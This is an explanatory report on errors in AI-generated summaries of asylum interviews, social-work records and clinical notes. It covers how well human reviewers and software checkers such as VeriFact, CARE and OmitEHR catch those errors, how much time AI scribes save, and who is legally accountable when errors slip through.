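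Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies the Home Office's model as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A newer model might well make fewer mistakes, but it would not resolve the group's other objections. Claimants are not told that AI has summarised their interview, the Home Office has not published the instructions it gives the model, and no independent audit is planned.

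Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that officials do not have to check a summary against the transcript. The minister's rule requires them to read all the evidence, but someone could do that and still not notice that the summary had given them the wrong idea of what mattered. Open Rights Group also argued in an earlier paper, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds a risk of misinterpretation. A claimant's words may already have passed through an interpreter, and the summary then removes the hesitations and odd phrases that might have alerted a reader to a bad translation.

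Foxglove, which campaigns for fair technology, wanted the Home Office to halt the rollout. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the Home Office refused to give Foxglove its equality impact assessment, which should set out how the tool might affect different groups. According to the pilot evaluation, such assessments exist and show that the tools comply with the law, but outsiders can't judge that without reading them.

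In October 2026, the Home Office repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the AI tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It said it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector, who had already found that one of the tools varied in effectiveness and reliability, has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

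Open Rights Group also disputes the efficiency gains. Since April 2026, monthly first decisions have averaged about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. Staffing and policy may also have changed, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the tool from these figures alone, but saving minutes on a transcript has not been enough to speed up the system.

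Asylum decisions have a long history of bias and arbitrariness, and Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, notes the argument that AI could in principle make them more equal. A tool that covered the same points in every interview might help an official who tends to overlook some of them. But claimants who appeal a refusal may still have their evidence summarised by AI. Immigration judges have approval to use Microsoft's Copilot for this, though not to analyse the evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*.

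### Harm through emphasis and tone

Suppose an asylum claimant says, "The soldiers came twice, maybe three times. I was hiding, so I couldn't see." One summary might read, "Soldiers came at least twice while the claimant was hiding." Another might read, "The claimant was unsure how many times soldiers came." Both are accurate, but the second could make an official doubt the whole account. A specialist checking for inaccurate or missing information might fail the second summary for leaving out that the claimant was hiding, or pass it because the claimant was unsure.

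The social workers' complaints raise the same difficulty. A draft may describe the family's dog at length and the parents' arguments in one line, or describe a frightened child in cold, clinical terms, without saying anything false. Reviewers who note every point worth correcting would count some of these problems as omissions, but reviewers who dismiss any arguable complaint would probably leave them out of the error rate.

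A slant is also hard to see in a single summary. The one that called an 84-year-old woman independent looks reasonable until it is compared with the man's. A social worker who knows the woman could object that she is struggling, but a manager working through a list of summaries would have no reason to question it. People slant records too, and Rickman did not compare the models with human writers. But a slant in the Home Office's tool could affect asylum claims across the country, rather than just one social worker's cases.

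Researchers can look for these patterns by changing one detail, as Rickman did with gender, and comparing large numbers of summaries. For asylum interviews, they could change the claimant's nationality or religion where the rest of the story would still make sense. They could then test whether the differences affect decisions by giving officials equally accurate summaries with different emphasis. The Home Office's pilot did not test this. Claimants could also point out misleading emphasis in their own cases if they saw the summary before the official made a decision.

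## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human review can remove most of the errors from a note. O'Kane and colleagues report that it cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But doctors dictated those notes in 2016, before AI scribes, and professional transcriptionists did most of the correcting, much more than the doctors who signed the notes.

### Dictated notes in 2016

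*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes from hospitals in Boston and Colorado. A doctor dictated each note, speech recognition software turned it into text, a transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. To find the errors, the researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying it at different speeds, and compared that transcript with the software's text, the transcriptionist's corrected version and the signed note.

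| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, even indirectly. In one example, an error changed a patient's response to a recommendation from "disagreed" to "did agree".

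The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors. The doctors then removed about half of the rest, which were harder to catch because a professional had already missed them. Some errors got past both. One doctor dictated a prescription for the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed, but the signed note left out "as needed".

Doctors who use an AI scribe usually have no transcriptionist to correct the draft first. The 2016 dictation software got about one word in 14 wrong, and its mistakes were often obvious nonsense, such as "driving an Academy" for "driving a Camry". An LLM's mistakes tend to read smoothly. Zhou and colleagues also counted only departures from the dictation, whereas an AI scribe chooses what to include as well.

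### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro's team tested doctors who had to check AI text alone. The texts were replies to patients' messages rather than notes, but the doctors similarly had to read a fluent draft, correct it if necessary and approve it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, and that four of the drafts contained errors.

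Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. Ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without prompt treatment.

According to epocrates, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it properly. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and another four to eight changed something else but left the error in.

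Only one of the 20 doctors fixed all four drafts, so the other 19 each sent at least one message with an error. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Because the patients were fictitious, the doctors may have taken less care than usual, and they had no past dealings with the patients to make them suspicious. With 20 doctors and four errors, the exact rates are uncertain. Still, doctors who normally catch nine errors in ten would be unlikely to produce these results.

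Clinicians did somewhat better in a small study from March and April 2026 that let them read the source and the AI text side by side. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians check AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. In the 38 reviews without error-finding software, the clinicians found 50.4% of the important sentences the summaries had left out. Their individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%. A review took 11.4 minutes on average.

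All three clinicians co-authored the study, and GPT-5 produced the list of important sentences. The clinicians marked about 33 sentences per review as missing, but only 15% of those were on GPT-5's list. Their score therefore partly reflects disagreement with GPT-5 about what a summary should include.

### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is automation bias, which can make people follow wrong advice or fail to act when software does not prompt them. The doctors who missed the child's ketoacidosis may have made the second mistake, since nothing in the draft suggested an emergency. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, adds that people check a text less carefully when it agrees with what they already think. A doctor who also suspected a stomach bug would have had little reason to question the draft.

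Sánchez describes an experiment that measured automation bias in 27 radiologists as they rated mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

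A doctor checking a note about a conversation they remember should be harder to mislead than one judging an image. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If so, automation bias should be worse when the scribe has deleted the recording or when checking a summary means reading a long chart.

Time pressure also seems to matter. The NYU residents who had three minutes to improve each hospital summary left more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in those written by physicians. William Small, who led that study, says in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) that users need to know AI "can convince clinicians" that its text is correct.

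Reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare, which was Wachter's worry about the fiftieth note. Bala (2026) makes the same argument in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* without new evidence, but research on other automated systems supports it.

Biro's team suspects that doctors in their experiment missed errors because most of the drafts were fine. However, four errors in 18 drafts is not especially rare, and the team did not vary the number of errors to see whether doctors caught a smaller share when there were fewer. Doctors missed most of the errors even at that rate, so rarity was probably not the only cause.

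Omissions may be hard to catch for a different reason, which is that a reader has to remember the missing fact without a prompt, while a false statement is there on the page to check. Topaz, a researcher, also says in The Hospitalist that a text with an omission still reads coherently. AI scribes could make remembering harder, because people tend to retain information better when they put it into words themselves.

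The explanation is plausible, but the experiments so far give it little support. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out that Biro's doctors caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. Bedi's clinicians found half the omissions and changed or removed 47% of the fabricated sentences. They rewrote so much of the text that they may have changed some of those sentences without noticing they were false.

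But Biro's doctors could reread the patient's message, and Bedi's clinicians could compare the summary with the original. A doctor signing a note at the end of the day has to rely on memory. To find out whether memory is the problem, researchers could plant omissions and fabrications in notes of real consultations, then ask doctors to review them with and without the transcript.

### Errors in a working day

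Suppose a doctor signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day, 5% of the drafts contain one serious error, and the doctor catches half of those errors. The 5% is close to the share of drafts in which physicians at the University of California, Davis, saw a potential for serious harm, and the catch rate is close to the average for Bedi's clinicians. The number of serious errors that reach the record is:

notes × error rate × share missed = 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 a day

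That is one serious error every two days, or 110 in a year of 220 working days. If the doctor caught only a third of them, as the doctors who checked messages did, the doctor would miss about 73 a year.

The doctor would find it hard to notice any of this. On about 36% of days (0.95^20), none of the 20 drafts would contain a serious error, so even perfect checking would find none. Over time, the doctor would catch one serious error in every 40 notes and, unaware of the ones they missed, might conclude that the scribe was wrong 2.5% of the time, half the true rate.

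The same calculation shows a limit to Bala's argument. Suppose a better scribe makes serious errors in only 1% of notes, and the doctor trusts it so much that they catch none. Then 20 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.2 serious errors a day reach the record, fewer than the 0.5 that the more alert doctor missed. In this example, lost vigilance could outweigh the improvement only if the scribe's error rate stayed above 2.5%. Patients would be better off with the better scribe, even though the doctor's review would no longer protect them.

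The example treats all serious errors as equally easy to catch. If doctors notice a wrong name more readily than a missing allergy, the errors they miss will be more dangerous on average than the ones they catch.

### What clinicians change in real drafts

Edit records from ordinary work at Davis show that doctors signed nearly 15% of AI notes without any edits, and Bala reports that they changed a median of 9% of the words.

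*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, from September 2024 to August 2025. The drafts came from two commercial AI scribes, and the notes covered 33 specialties. The researchers divided the edits into 713 passages and recorded what each one concerned.

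| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| How certain a statement was | 4.1% |

The shares overlap because one edit could concern several subjects. Many of the changes could affect care. Clinicians corrected drug names and doses, changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, and replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction after a test came back negative. They also changed "due to" to "likely due to". This fits what the Irvine clinicians said in interviews about drafts sounding too sure, but such edits were less common than the interviews might suggest.

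Other edits supplied details the scribe may not have heard. A hand surgeon added measurements for individual fingers, and a neurologist rewrote a brief assessment as a plan for several separate problems. Clinicians also cut long accounts of patients' social circumstances and turned paragraphs into lists.

So clinicians do more than correct spelling. But the sample included only notes that someone had edited, and the researchers had no recordings, so they could not tell which edits fixed errors or how many errors remained. Light editing could mean that the draft was good or that the reader was hurried, as at NYU. Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking either, since several doctors in Biro's study reworded a message but left the dangerous part unchanged.

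Editing times vary widely. In a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that emergency department doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section per adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Social workers reported editing times ranging from two minutes to an hour or more.

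Researchers found that correcting an AI-drafted reply to a patient can take longer than writing one from scratch, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes their analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. They also compared drafts by six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with replies from health professionals. The drafts often contained errors or unnecessary detail, and often failed to ask the patient a relevant question.

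Doctors can also ignore the drafts, but they may have to read them first. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received between October 2023 and August 2024. The AI also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per response in research at NYU, though reviewing and editing them might offset that saving.

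### Errors that patients find

Healthwatch England says it has heard several stories of patients noticing errors that a health professional had missed, including the false diagnosis described at the start. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes in the NHS app that didn't match their memory of the appointment or what they had meant to say.

When a false diagnosis reaches the patient, whoever was supposed to check the text has failed to correct it, so reports like these prove that review sometimes fails. They do not show whether the clinician missed the error or never read the text. They also cannot show how often review fails, because only 44 people sent in stories, all by choice, and people with bad experiences have more reason to write than people whose notes were fine. These patients would never have seen the errors that clinicians corrected, and many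 of the errors that clinicians missed are probably in notes that no patient has read.

Some reports are also difficult to interpret. The notes about the patient with the communication disability may have been wrong, or they may have recorded the patient's words accurately but not the intended meaning. Without a recording, it is hard to know which. If the patient's GP had misunderstood the patient in the same way, the GP could have read the notes carefully and seen nothing wrong.

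In Healthwatch England's poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with AI scribes if the health professional clearly committed to checking the text. Judging by the experiments, that commitment would protect patients less than many of them probably assume.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Careful checking takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using a scribe. The measured savings are modest. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a 24-week randomised trial with 66 clinicians in which Abridge's scribe cut documentation time by about 22 minutes a day. Another randomised trial from 2025 compared two commercial scribes with usual care. O'Kane and colleagues report that only one reduced note-writing time compared with usual care, and that the changes were small.

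Larger studies that did not assign scribes at random found similar savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes one that followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, of whom 1,809 started using a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, those with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation than expected without one. Their total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, so a little of the work may have moved elsewhere in the record, but the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

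In an emergency department, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of 72.6 seconds per patient, or about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but doctors may still have chosen to use the scribe when they expected the note to be easy.

A comparison group can make a large difference to such results. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time in notes fell by half a minute per patient, from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, while the time for doctors without a scribe fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. The scribe may therefore have saved only about 12 seconds per patient.

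O'Kane and colleagues found that studies with financial ties to the product reported time savings more consistently than independent ones. Doctors' own estimates can also be too high. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors surveyed said they saved hours a week outside clinic time, but the record system's logs showed that they saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. The two results are not directly comparable because the logs covered only the heaviest users, while the survey covered everyone.

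Researchers usually take these times from the record system's logs, which already include any checking doctors do there, so more careful checking would reduce the time saved. The Abridge trial's saving of 22 minutes a day, spread over 20 notes, is about 65 seconds a note. One extra minute of checking per note would use up nearly all of it. The clinicians in Bedi's study took more than 11 minutes to compare a summary with its source and edit it, and still missed half of the omissions on the list.

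*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that, in a simulated primary care clinic, documentation took up 36.3% of an appointment without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But once the researchers included the time spent reviewing and editing the AI note, appointments with a scribe were not significantly shorter.

Doctors may still prefer checking to typing. The Abridge trial found less work exhaustion, and *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that two scribes, DAX and Nabla, both improved clinicians' wellbeing in a randomised trial. A clinic could spend the saved minutes on checking, but managers may want them for appointments. In the study of five institutions, clinicians who took up a scribe saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

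## What would make checking work better?

A doctor who signs 20 notes a day cannot spend 11 minutes checking each one. Services could change how and when people review a draft, or have software look for errors first. Most of these changes help more with false statements than with omissions.

### Changes for the people who check

| Change | Errors it could catch | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
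| A link from each statement to its source | Fabrications and distortions | The service must keep the recording or transcript | Indirect: some Home Office officials saved little time because their summaries had no references |
| Review straight after the visit | Omissions above all | A few minutes between patients | Indirect: doctors who review hours later have to rely on older memories |
| A second trained reviewer | Any error that the recording can reveal | Another salary, and a delay | Transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors from dictated notes in 2016 |
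| Review by the patient | Mistakes in the patient's own story | Time at the end of the visit | Individual cases, such as the false report of demyelination |

Links can't reveal an omission, because a symptom that was left out has no sentence to link. They also speed up checking only for doctors who click on them.

The second reviewer has the best figure, but it comes from dictated notes, where errors were easier to spot. A human scribe who corrects an AI draft would probably have to listen to the recording. At normal speed, 20 visits of 15 minutes each would take five hours. One reviewer could therefore serve only one or two doctors, unless the reviewer listened to just selected passages.

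Showing patients the draft before they leave would combine two of these changes. The draft is usually ready within about a minute, while the doctor and patient still remember the conversation. The patient could point out that it is her sister who has asthma, and the doctor could add findings from the examination. This would not work for patients who cannot read their notes.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

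Reviewers may be harder to mislead if they decide what a note should contain before they read it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In the Yale study, medical students did this by writing their own notes before they saw the AI scribe's. Talwalkar and colleagues think this order may be why the AI notes had so little effect on quality.

One part of the students' notes, the chief complaint, did seem to get worse after the students saw the AI notes. This short statement of why the patient came should include how long the symptoms have lasted, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave the duration there. The number of students with a fully acceptable chief complaint fell from 21 to 16, and the number with an unacceptable one rose from 3 to 7. This could be chance, since it was one of ten comparisons and only just reached the usual threshold for significance. If the effect is real, some students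 dropped a detail they had already written down because the AI version lacked it. Yet 26 of the 47 students said the AI note left out important details.

Of the 12 students with the lowest scores, 9 improved after seeing the AI note, while two-thirds of the highest-scoring group got worse. Some of this would happen even if the AI note had no effect, because people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the second time.

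No group saw the AI draft first, so the study can't show that writing first protects anyone. Writing a full note first would also leave the doctor with little need for a scribe. Doctors could more quickly write one line with the diagnosis and plan before opening the draft. That might protect their main judgement, but it would not help them notice that the draft had left out an allergy.

### Software that checks each statement

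Checking every statement against a record by hand is slow. For *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians judged 13,290 statements from hospital course summaries, with three clinicians per statement. It took them 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, one person would need more than an hour to check a 30-statement summary.

VeriFact, the software being tested, automates the process. An LLM first splits the summary into short claims that can each be true or false, because a single sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. The software splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant statements from the record. The LLM then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

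In one example, a summary said a man with an infected bile duct had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nurses' notes recorded that the tube was for a procedure, so the software labelled the claim as not supported. Splitting sentences into claims can also create errors. One sentence listed several tests and several normal results, and the software extracted from it the claim that a heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eye.

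In the 2025 version, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of the sentences in AI-written summaries, and on 88.8% of the shorter claims. Fox and colleagues report a best result of 93.2% for the version published in 2026. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) contains the labelled statements, so other teams can test their own software on them.

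Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this work, but the comparison favours the software because it measures VeriFact against a consensus of clinicians and each clinician against a colleague. A consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's answers, so a clinician would probably agree with it more often than with a colleague. Most statements in the AI summaries were true, so much of the agreement was on statements that nobody doubted. When at least one clinician thought a statement was not supported, clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. Reviewers most need help with these statements, but the right answer is often unclear.

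VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, partly because the doctors knew things that weren't in the available notes. The same could happen when a doctor edits an AI draft. If the doctor adds that the patient looked frightened, VeriFact may flag the addition because it isn't in the record. VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it would approve a false diagnosis copied from an earlier note.

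Some checks don't need an LLM. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules to compare numbers, dates and negatives in summaries with the record. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, their software scored 0.89 for precision, the share of its positive results that were right, and 0.82 for recall, the share of actual positives it found. Rules like these are easy to inspect and always give the same answer, which makes them useful for checking doses.

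Other software scores a whole summary at once. *Artificial Authority* describes an AI judge, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, whose quality scores closely matched those of clinicians. It took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about 10 minutes. The scores are useful for comparing products, but a doctor can't tell from a score which sentence to correct.

### Why AI judges miss omissions

Software that only checks the statements in a summary cannot find what the summary left out. Asking an LLM whether anything important is missing also works badly.

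*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a test with 500 pairs of notes, each pair identical except for one planted error. The researchers removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or changed something in the other 202. They could not use clinicians' notes as the answer key because all 98 they checked differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered.

A GPT model judged the notes in eight ways, which differed in what it had to check, how it answered and how many times it was asked. Across these methods, it rated the flawed note below the correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions. Ties counted as half, and guessing would have given 50%. A Gemini model showed the same gap.

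In practice there is no correct version of the note to compare with, and the results for single notes were worse. Two of the eight methods flagged at least 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about 32% of the correct ones. The other six flagged few notes of either kind. Rewording the question, taking several votes and using software to search for better instructions did not produce a usable detector.

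The researchers think omissions are hard to catch because they leave no text to check. A model can compare a wrong dose in the note with the transcript, but a missing fact gives it nothing to look up. They therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. One version used a separate step for each part of the work, and the other used a single long instruction and more computing time for reasoning.

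| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight at a low false-alarm rate | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Facts checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its importance |
| Facts checked within one instruction | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The single instruction cost under 5 cents a note, and the separate steps cost about ten times as much. Both are a clear improvement but still miss most omissions. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, which is close to the rate in the census. The single instruction would flag about 55 of them and 53 of the 850 correct notes. About half its warnings would be false, and it would miss the other 95 notes with omissions.

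Those rates come from notes that the researchers built for the test. At the same cut-off, the single instruction flagged 44% of the notes from commercial scribes in which the census had found no error. A hospital would have to set its own cut-off using notes that people had already checked.

### Learning from what doctors include

A list of facts is less helpful for a long hospital record, because most of its contents don't belong in a summary. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained software to predict what does belong there from the summaries that doctors had written in the past. It works in four steps:

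1. An LLM compares 2.9 million sentences from 5,000 hospital admissions with the doctors' own summaries, and labels each sentence according to whether the summary reflects its content.
2. A smaller model learns from these labels to predict which sentences a doctor would use.
3. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the record and keeps the top 100.
4. An LLM checks whether the AI summary covers each of the 100, and the software lists those it does not cover as possible omissions.

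The first two steps happen only once. After that, the LLM never has to read the whole record, so a longer stay adds little to the cost. Checking a summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents.

Two clinicians then reviewed possible omissions from 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each summary, they saw the top ten from OmitEHR and the top ten from a pipeline in which an LLM judged the importance of every sentence. They did not know which system had produced which.

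| | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's suggestions were clearly better. The test doesn't show how many omissions it failed to suggest, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission to find them. The test also didn't deliberately include unimportant sentences, so some of the clinicians' confirmations may reflect a tendency to say yes. They agreed on only half of the 141, which suggests that people would disagree about what to add even if the software found every omission.

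The model also learns doctors' habits, including bad ones. If doctors have usually left patients' housing problems out of their summaries, the model will learn to rank those problems low, and the software is unlikely to flag an AI summary that omits them.

### Deciding how much to flag

All these systems need a rule that flags enough to catch errors, but not so much that the reviewer might as well read the whole record. Bedi and colleagues' software, CARE, sets this rule with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to limit how often a rule will fail on new ones.

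To detect fabrications, CARE has an LLM rate each sentence in the summary five times for how well the source supports it. CARE averages the ratings into a score from 0 to 1 and flags every sentence at or below a cut-off. If a hospital chooses a limit of 15%, the guarantee is that on average no more than 15% of new summaries will contain an unflagged fabricated sentence.

To find the cut-off, someone first has to identify the fabrications in a set of earlier summaries. A summary counts as a failure if at least one of its fabrications goes unflagged. CARE then chooses the lowest cut-off for which:

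(failures + 1) ÷ (summaries + 1) ≤ 0.15

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next summary will be a failure. Here is an invented example with 99 summaries:

| Cut-off | Failures | (Failures + 1) ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 21 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.10 |

CARE would choose 0.6, because a higher cut-off would flag more sentences than the guarantee requires. In a new summary with three sentences that scored 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, it would flag only the one that scored 0.5.

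To flag omissions, CARE has to set two cut-offs together, one for how important a source sentence is and one for how likely the summary is to have left it out. Setting the first properly and then simply adding the second left between 19% and 50% of omissions unflagged. CARE guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the average share of a document's omissions that go unflagged is at most 15%. This takes at least 19 documents with known omissions. With fewer, even a perfect result could too easily be luck, since 0.85^18 is above 0.05 and 0.85^19 is below it.

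The guarantees hold only if new documents come from the same population as the earlier ones. A hospital that changes its summarising software or starts using CARE in another specialty has to set the cut-offs again. The guarantees also depend on the error labels, which were generated by GPT-5 in this study. When two clinicians labelled 15 consultation summaries instead, CARE failed to flag 6.7% of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's. Because the limits are averages, CARE could meet them and still fail much more often for patients with rare diseases.

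Meeting the omission target can also require flagging a lot of text. CARE flagged 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts but 66% of those in the longest hospital records, or about 236 sentences per patient. A doctor who has to read two-thirds of a record gains little from the software.

The clinician study described earlier also included 37 reviews with the CARE software. In those reviews, either the clinician or the software marked 79.0% of the omissions, up from 50.4% without CARE, and the reviews took no longer. Clinicians themselves marked 60.3%, but that increase could be due to chance.

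CARE's flags showed reviewers more errors, but it isn't clear that the final summaries improved. According to an automated check, editing reduced omissions about as much with CARE as without it. Clinicians also edited fabricated sentences at about the same rate whether or not CARE had flagged them.

### Could software replace the reviewer?

For some records, software might do the checking alone. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes expert review as too slow and expensive for routine quality checks. Many texts now get little or no review, and officials have used thousands of asylum summaries that no specialist had checked. A 20-second software check that costs a few cents would be better than nothing. Software also doesn't get tired, and human reviewers can miss many errors. Doctors who checked AI-drafted messages missed about two-thirds of the errors planted in them.

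But the best method for finding omissions in notes still misses more than 60% of the notes that have them. Software can't tell from a transcript that the patient winced, and it can't be held responsible for a mistake. The checker may also share the writer's weaknesses, as could have happened in the VeriFact study, where the same LLM wrote the summaries and judged them. And a company could make its product look safer by changing the checker's instructions, since instructions had a large effect on the error count in the census re-review.

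The benefit of adding software to a doctor's review depends on how the doctor reacts to it. Suppose a doctor catches half of all omissions and software catches 37%, independently of each other. Together they would miss 0.5 × 0.63, or about 32%. If the doctor came to rely on the software and personally caught only 21%, together they would miss 0.79 × 0.63, or about 50%, the same as the doctor working without software. The three clinicians who used CARE showed no sign of such a drop, but they knew they were in a study and used it for only 37 reviews.

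Software could most safely replace routine review when the whole source is in writing and a mistake would do little harm. An example is an overview for a doctor who will open the full record anyway. Software is a poor replacement for the clinician who signs a consultation note, because part of the source is in that clinician's memory. Asylum and child protection summaries have written sources, but a mistake could do great harm, and a summary with misleading emphasis might pass every check.

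A service that dropped routine review should still have people check a random sample, including texts that the software had not flagged. If they found no serious errors in 300 texts, the true rate would probably be below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce that result only about one time in twenty. This holds only if they catch the serious errors in the sample, so they would need the source and far more time than a doctor has when signing notes.

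## Who answers for an error, and what do the rules require?

When an error gets past every check, the person who signed the text and their employer usually have to answer for it. Nobody can sue the software. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a taskforce chaired by one of England's most senior judges has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A patient can try to sue the developer, but a claim against the hospital is usually easier to win.

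### What a signature does

A clinician who signs an AI draft adopts it as their own note. *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, from MDDUS, which defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, warns that the clinician whose name is on the record is accountable if important details are wrong or missing. The General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, similarly sets standards for the people who use technologies and does not approve the technologies themselves, as its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* explains.

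Signing the note does not make the doctor liable for every mistake in it, though. To win compensation for negligence in England, a patient has to prove that the care fell below an acceptable standard and that this caused harm. The standard comes from two court cases, Bolam and Bolitho. Roughly, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same, provided that the colleagues' view withstands logical scrutiny. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, says that this standard still applies to care involving AI, but that no case has yet clarified how.

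Suppose an AI scribe leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, a GP signs the note, and a colleague later prescribes penicillin. The patient's lawyers would argue that a responsible GP would have noticed the omission. The GP's lawyers could cite the experiment in which most doctors missed most of the planted errors to argue that missing one is normal. A judge might reply that a common practice can still be unreasonable, especially if the GP's training had covered omissions. NHS Resolution expects patients to challenge clinicians who disregarded a tool's known limitations.

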